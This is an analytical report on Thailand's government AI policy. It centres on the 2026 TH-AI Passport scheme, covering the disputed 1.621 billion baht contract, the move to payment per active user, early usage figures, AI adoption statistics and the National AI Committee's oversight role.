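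The 2025 edition is hard to compare with earlier ones because Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who wrote it for Oxford Insights, now ask how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. They use 69 indicators in six pillars and cover 195 countries. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, reported that Thailand was 32nd in the December 2025 release, but it was 34th in the corrected version of January 2026. That still put it second in Southeast Asia, behind Singapore and four places ahead of Malaysia, which had ranked above it in 2024.

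| Pillar in the 2025 edition | Thailand's score | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 88.00 | A clear national vision, resources and international cooperation |
| Public sector adoption | 85.86 | Testing and expanding AI in government; online services |
| Governance | 70.44 | Principles and rules that protect people's rights |
| AI infrastructure | 56.38 | Computing power, technical systems and data |
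| Development and diffusion | 52.58 | The AI industry, skills and wider use |
| Resilience | 37.35 | Handling the social, economic, environmental and security effects of AI |

A national vision still counts under policy capacity, where Thailand scores highest. Its lowest score is for resilience, about ten points below the world average. Oxford Insights may depend more on governments for its information in future. In August 2026 it explained that it was inviting them to submit evidence because officials know about projects that outside researchers miss. But a well-organised ministry could also improve its country's score by sending in better paperwork.

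The score for public sector adoption is the tenth highest in the world, ahead of Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Thailand did much worse in the OECD's 2025 Digital Government Index, scoring 0.48 against a member average of 0.70. Its lowest scores were for offering services before people ask for them (0.31), shared digital systems for government (0.34) and designing services around users (0.37), according to Thai PBS World's *OECD*, a news report on the results. The OECD index covers digital government in general, not just AI, and compares Thailand with mostly richer countries, so both results can be right. But an agency that struggles to design an ordinary online service around its users will probably have the same trouble with an AI service.

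## The TH-AI Passport, agency budgets and AI adoption in 2026

The Digital Ministry's main AI project of 2026 was the TH-AI Passport, which offers up to five million people aged 15 or older one year of access to paid AI models, along with lessons on how to use them. At the launch, Digital Minister Chaichanok Chidchob called preparing Thais for AI a key mission under the 2022–2027 plan, according to Xinhua's *Thailand launches state-backed AI access scheme after 1.3 mln sign-ups* (2026).

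### The contract and where the money came from

On 7 April 2026 the ministry signed a 1.621 billion baht contract with TH Joint Venture, a partnership between Turnkey Communication Services and Human Intelligent. The companies were to put more than 30 AI models from 14 developers on one platform, along with about 130 courses. Users have to continue taking lessons and collecting points to keep access to the better models, an arrangement the contractor calls "Learn to Earn".

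The money for the Passport came from the Digital Economy and Society Development Fund, which had also given ThaiLLM a grant about one-twentieth the size of the Passport contract. The fund receives 2 billion baht a year from the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, Thai PBS World reported. Patchara Anuntasilpa, the ministry's permanent secretary, said the fund had 1.8–1.9 billion baht available, so the Passport contract took up most of it.

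Chaichanok explained that Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul's government took office on 1 October 2025, too late for the annual budget. The ministry could not get emergency central funds in time either, according to The Nation. Critics disliked the route because such funds do not need the usual cabinet approval. Mana Nimitmongkol, chairman of the Anti-Corruption Organization of Thailand, said politicians often place their associates on the teams that manage such funds. The ministry replied that the economic cabinet and the Comptroller General's Department had vetted the spending.

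### Objections to the tender

Pawoot Pongvitayapanu, an MP for the opposition People's Party, raised the project in parliament on 28 May. The Nation (2026) reported that he said the fund had never approved anything so quickly and that bidders had only 34 days to prepare. Chaichanok answered that the whole process had taken more than five months. By the ministry's own dates, 17 November to 7 April, it took slightly less than five. His answer is fair on the total time, but it does not address the 34 days, which is what mattered to a company deciding whether to bid.

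The opposition later said the ministry had also tightened the delivery schedule. The draft shown to economic ministers in November 2025 allowed 90 days to open registration and 120 to start the service, but by the public hearing in December these had become 30 and 90 days, according to RYT9's *ครม. เงาจี้รัฐยกเลิก TH-AI Passport* (2026). Short deadlines help a bidder that has already done some of the work. Registration opened 134 days after the contract was signed and the service started after 146 days, so the project would have missed even the looser deadlines if they were counted from the signing.

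Pricing was a more serious problem. The winning group bid only 1.76% below the reference price, the state's estimate of what the work should cost, and one of its members had helped set that price. Patchara acknowledged the overlap but said the ministry had asked eight companies for prices because it needed industry figures, and companies might refuse to help if doing so barred them from bidding. One of the rival bidding groups had not supplied any prices. His explanation is a reasonable defence of asking companies, but it doesn't show that competition brought the price down. Price counted for only 20% of the marks and technical ability for the other 80%.

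Rukchanok Srinork, the People's Party MP who chairs the House budget-monitoring committee, objected to the publicity requirements, which called for digital screens in convenience stores and at Suvarnabhumi Airport. She said few operators could provide them. Her colleagues said the store screens, at 6,000 points in 1,500 branches, were not in the November draft. Patchara denied that the terms favoured anyone and said the project needed a contractor with experience of billion-baht state computer systems. That need might justify the technical requirements, but it does not explain why the contractor had to provide the screens.

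Critics also alleged favouritism. Pawoot said the winning companies had links to business groups close to a political party and had won other contracts under ministries run by Bhumjaithai, the ruling party. Rukchanok said a company file on the project dated from 27 October 2025, before the public hearing and the tender. Chaichanok denied interfering and said procurement details were outside his responsibility. Mana rejected this, arguing that ministers must answer for abuse of such funds.

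Rukchanok's committee agreed on 16 July to refer its concerns to the Department of Special Investigation, the state auditor and the National Anti-Corruption Commission, according to Thairath Online's *TH-AI Passport Contract Submitted to Attorney General* (2026). By then, Chaichanok had declined to appear before the committee three times in a row. The allegations remain unproven.

### Was it good value?

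The ministry's main argument for the passport's value was its low price. Spending 1.621 billion baht on five million people over 12 months works out to about 27 baht per person per month. A subscription to one leading model costs US$19–20 a month, and The Nation reported that private platforms combining several models charge around 259 baht.

Prinya Hom-Anek, who runs two technology companies, doubted that 27 baht per person per month could buy a true "pro" service and expected something between the free and paid versions. The 27 baht average also depended on all five million people joining. With 500,000 users, the same lump sum would have been about 270 baht per person per month, more than the private platforms charge.

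Pawoot questioned the target of five million, saying officials had told a House committee that they divided the fund's spare money by about 300 baht a head. Chaichanok said he was unaware of that calculation. Patchara said instead that the ministry had set a minimum target of 10% of the roughly 50 million people who were economically active. But he also said the ministry had originally aimed for 10 million and cut the number to fit the budget, which largely concedes Pawoot's point. The 10 million may have come from the National AI Committee's 2025 target for AI users.

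The ministry's assurances about privacy changed between May and August. In May, Chaichanok said that buying through a Thai intermediary would keep citizens' data from being processed abroad. In August the ministry still said it would store and process personal data in Thailand. But it also said the system would mask sensitive details and then send users' prompts to AI providers in Thailand and overseas, which could not keep the prompts or train models on them. Masking is a safeguard, but a weaker one than keeping all the data in the country. Tamthee Sukchotirat, an expert on government technology, pointed out that the service's own terms class prompts as personal data.

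### From a lump sum to payment per active user

In June, Patchara said the terms of reference could no longer change because they were part of a signed contract. Rukchanok called the ministry's public forum on 11 June a "whitewashing" exercise for that reason. But within weeks, officials were negotiating a change to the payment terms, and by 16 July the new version was waiting for the Attorney General's review.

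Rukchanok and the ministry disagree about how much the amendment changed. Rukchanok said the state would originally have paid 1.6 billion baht whether ten people or a million used the service. The ministry said the old contract already required five million logins and penalised the contractor for any shortfall, according to bangkokbiznews' *แกะสูตร Pay Per Use 'TH-AI Passport'* (2026). In its view, the amendment only clarified the original intention. That seems inconsistent with what officials said in June, when they were still discussing whether the state would have to pay in full if use fell short. The new terms are also stricter, because they replaced a single login with a much harder test.

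The state now pays 24.6951 baht a month for each active user. An active user is someone who has reached "Innovator", the higher of the platform's two levels, and uses the service at least once in the month. According to RYT9's *ดีอี โชว์ยอดลงทละเบียน TH-AI Passport 1.47 ล้านคน* (2026), the person must also take lessons and collect enough points that month to meet a threshold set by BDE, the office that runs the scheme.

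People who joined in the first three months got Innovator status free for 30 days. After that they need 100 points a month to keep it. Anyone who registers after 30 November 2026 starts as a Beginner and has to earn Innovator status. It is unclear whether someone in the free 30 days counts as active without taking a lesson. Someone who drops back to Beginner should cost the state nothing, however often they use the basic tools.

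By 11 September, 1.52 million people had registered. If all of them counted as active, the state would owe about 37.5 million baht a month. The table shows the cost for other numbers of users, and the monthly cost per user if the state had paid the full lump sum.

| Active users each month | New contract, per month | New contract, over 12 months | Old lump sum, per user per month |
|---|---|---|---|
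| 100,000 | 2.5 million baht | 30 million baht | 1,351 baht |
| 500,000 | 12.3 million baht | 148 million baht | 270 baht |
| 1.52 million | 37.5 million baht | 450 million baht | 89 baht |
| 5 million | 123.5 million baht | 1.48 billion baht | 27 baht |

Assuming there is no minimum payment, the change therefore moved most of the risk of low use from the state to the contractor. It also gave the contractor a strong incentive to bring people back for a lesson every month. This is better than rewarding sign-ups, although a person can collect points without learning much.

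### The first weeks of use

Registration opened on 19 August, and more than 1.13 million people signed up by the early afternoon of 21 August. The day before registration opened, BDE wrote to all government agencies asking them to publicise the scheme. It also asked the Science and Education ministries to help reach students. Some of the early rush may therefore reflect official encouragement. Registrations then slowed sharply, with only about 50,000 people joining between 3 and 11 September.

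The service opened on 31 August and attracted about 100,000 users on the first day, according to Thairath Online's *TH-Ai Passport Thai Language Issues* (2026), whose English version misdates the launch to 2023. Rukchanok used the first-day figure to estimate that the government would pay about 2.5 million baht a month. This is probably too low, because people who don't use the service every day can still count as active for the month.

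Three days after the opening, BDE could not give an active-user figure, and it told Thai PBS that the contractor had not explained why. BDE said it was pressing the company for a dashboard. The contractor's pay now depends on the number of active users, so BDE needs a way to check it.

| | To 3 September | To 11 September |
|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 1.47 million | 1.52 million |
| Prompts | More than 4 million | 8.72 million |
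| Lesson completions | 722,030 | 1,297,924 |
| Certificates for whole courses | 113,758 | 139,519 |

PostToday's *BDE แจง TH-AI Passport จ่ายตามใช้งานจริง* (2026) gives the later figures, which suggest that interest faded after the launch. Users sent about a million prompts a day in the first four days and about 590,000 a day in the next eight. More than 80% of the certificates date from the first four days.

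The lesson figures are hard to interpret because RYT9 describes the 722,030 as users, while PostToday gives the later number in lessons. On 12 September bangkokbiznews reported just over 500,000 "concurrent users". This probably means that about 500,000 people had used the service since it opened, as it is hard to believe that a third of everyone registered was online at once. If so, the 722,030 must be lessons too, because more people can't have finished a lesson than had used the platform.

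On that reading, about a third of those registered had tried the Passport, sending an average of 17 prompts each. That is decent uptake for 12 days, but those users equal a tenth of the five million places. BDE does not appear to have published usage figures since, so the number who became regular users is unknown.

Early users complained most about images, including distorted Thai lettering. Others wanted better video, data analysis and more accurate answers. Chaichanok urged critics to try the service before judging it and promised to improve its Thai. He also found that some students on prepaid phone plans wanted to use it but worried about data charges. AIS, a mobile operator, offered its customers unlimited data inside the app for 29 baht a month, which is more than the state pays per user for the AI.

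By December the scheme was expanding to software developers. Thailand Business News' *Thailand launches AiPASS 3.0 with Nvidia* (2026), published on 6 December, uses the platform's other name, AiPASS, and reports a third phase with 50,000 free API keys. This "third phase" is probably a stage of the existing service, because in August the minister was still saying that he would consider a second phase only after the first year.

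### AI money in fiscal years 2026 and 2027

The Passport also shows that the 25-billion-baht framework of August 2025 settled little. The framework included 6 billion baht for workforce development, but two months later the Digital Ministry could not find budget money for a national AI training scheme and had to seek money from the fund.

Before the Passport's first phase had opened, the ministry requested 900 million baht for the second phase in fiscal year 2027. At the current rate, that would pay for about three million active users for a year, twice as many people as had registered by September.

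The fund may be able to pay for a second phase by itself. If the number of active users never rises above 1.52 million, the first phase will cost at most about 450 million baht, leaving nearly 1.2 billion of the original contract sum unspent. Patchara said the fund does not have to return money left at the end of a fiscal year to the Treasury. The savings could therefore go to a second phase, unless the fund has promised them to something else.

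Together, the contract and the request come to 2.52 billion baht, about a tenth of the 25 billion baht framework. This total doesn't measure how much of the framework the government has delivered, because the contract money came from outside the state budget, the other sum was only a request, and other agencies have their own AI projects. Rukchanok said similar schemes at the Education and Science ministries brought the total to nearly 10 billion baht. That would be two-fifths of the framework, but she was arguing against the projects, and her total may include work that others would not call AI.

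### How many Thais use AI

The ministry justified the Passport by citing *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, which put Thailand's AI usage rate at 10.7%. The Nation reported that this ranked the country 89th in the world, below the global average of 16.3% and behind Vietnam (23.5%), Malaysia (19.7%) and Singapore (60.9%).

The ministry, citing the Microsoft AI Economy Institute, said 12.4% of working-age Thais used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, against a global average of 17.8%. If these figures are comparable with the earlier ones, Thailand's share rose by 1.7 percentage points and the global average by 1.5, which narrowed the gap by only 0.2 points.

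These numbers are far below a 2025 estimate that "more than 70%" of Thais used AI in daily life. The higher figure probably includes AI built into maps, cameras and social media, which people use without choosing to. Generative AI means tools such as chatbots that produce text or images on request. Among the 50 million people the ministry considers economically active, 12.4% would be about 6 million users. By that measure, the committee's target of 10 million AI users would require about 4 million more.

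Little of the rise to 12.4% can be credited to the plan. The Passport opened five months after the quarter ended, and use was growing at a similar pace worldwide. Earlier training under the plan may have helped, but measuring its effect would require comparing people who took the courses with similar people who did not. The Microsoft figure measures use by individuals, so it does not show whether the plan is near its target of 600 agencies and firms using AI.

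The ministry wants the Passport to raise the AI adoption rate from 10.7% to 20% by 2027. In May Chaichanok mentioned about 23%. The five million places equal 10% of the economically active population, so the 20% target seems to assume that every place will be filled by someone new to AI. Many early registrants were probably using free chatbots already. Even if none were, 1.52 million active users would add only about three percentage points, and 500,000 would add one.

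### Who was in charge?

On 15 June Natthaphong Ruengpanyawut, leader of the People's Party, asked why the prime minister had not called a meeting of the National AI Committee since the change of government. The committee includes the digital, science and education ministries, and he argued that it should have been directing projects like the Passport. If he was right, the committee had gone more than eight months without meeting under Anutin, soon after its long vacancy of 2023–2024 ended.

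The National AI Committee may have met later. In September the government approved strategies for the next AI action plans, which is work the committee would normally oversee. But the main decisions on the Passport were made much earlier. The ministry says the project went through the ministry's own computer committee, the economic cabinet, the fund's committee and the Comptroller General's Department. Its timeline does not include the National AI Committee, although the minister later presented the Passport as part of the plan. This is stronger evidence for UNESCO's description of implementation as "fragmented" than the fact that several ministries run AI projects.

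Dividing the work makes sense because the two lead ministries have different expertise, and separate funding can keep projects such as ThaiLLM going when the committee stops working. Making every scheme wait for a body of more than 40 members could also have delayed the Passport by another year.

Pawoot wanted the 1.6 billion baht to go to computing hardware, ThaiLLM and vouchers for small firms, with success measured by productivity and income instead of the number of places given out. One weakness of his proposal is that more hardware would do little for someone who has never used a chatbot. The National AI Committee exists to make decisions like the choice between his proposal and the TH-AI Passport, but the ministry that already had access to the fund made this one.
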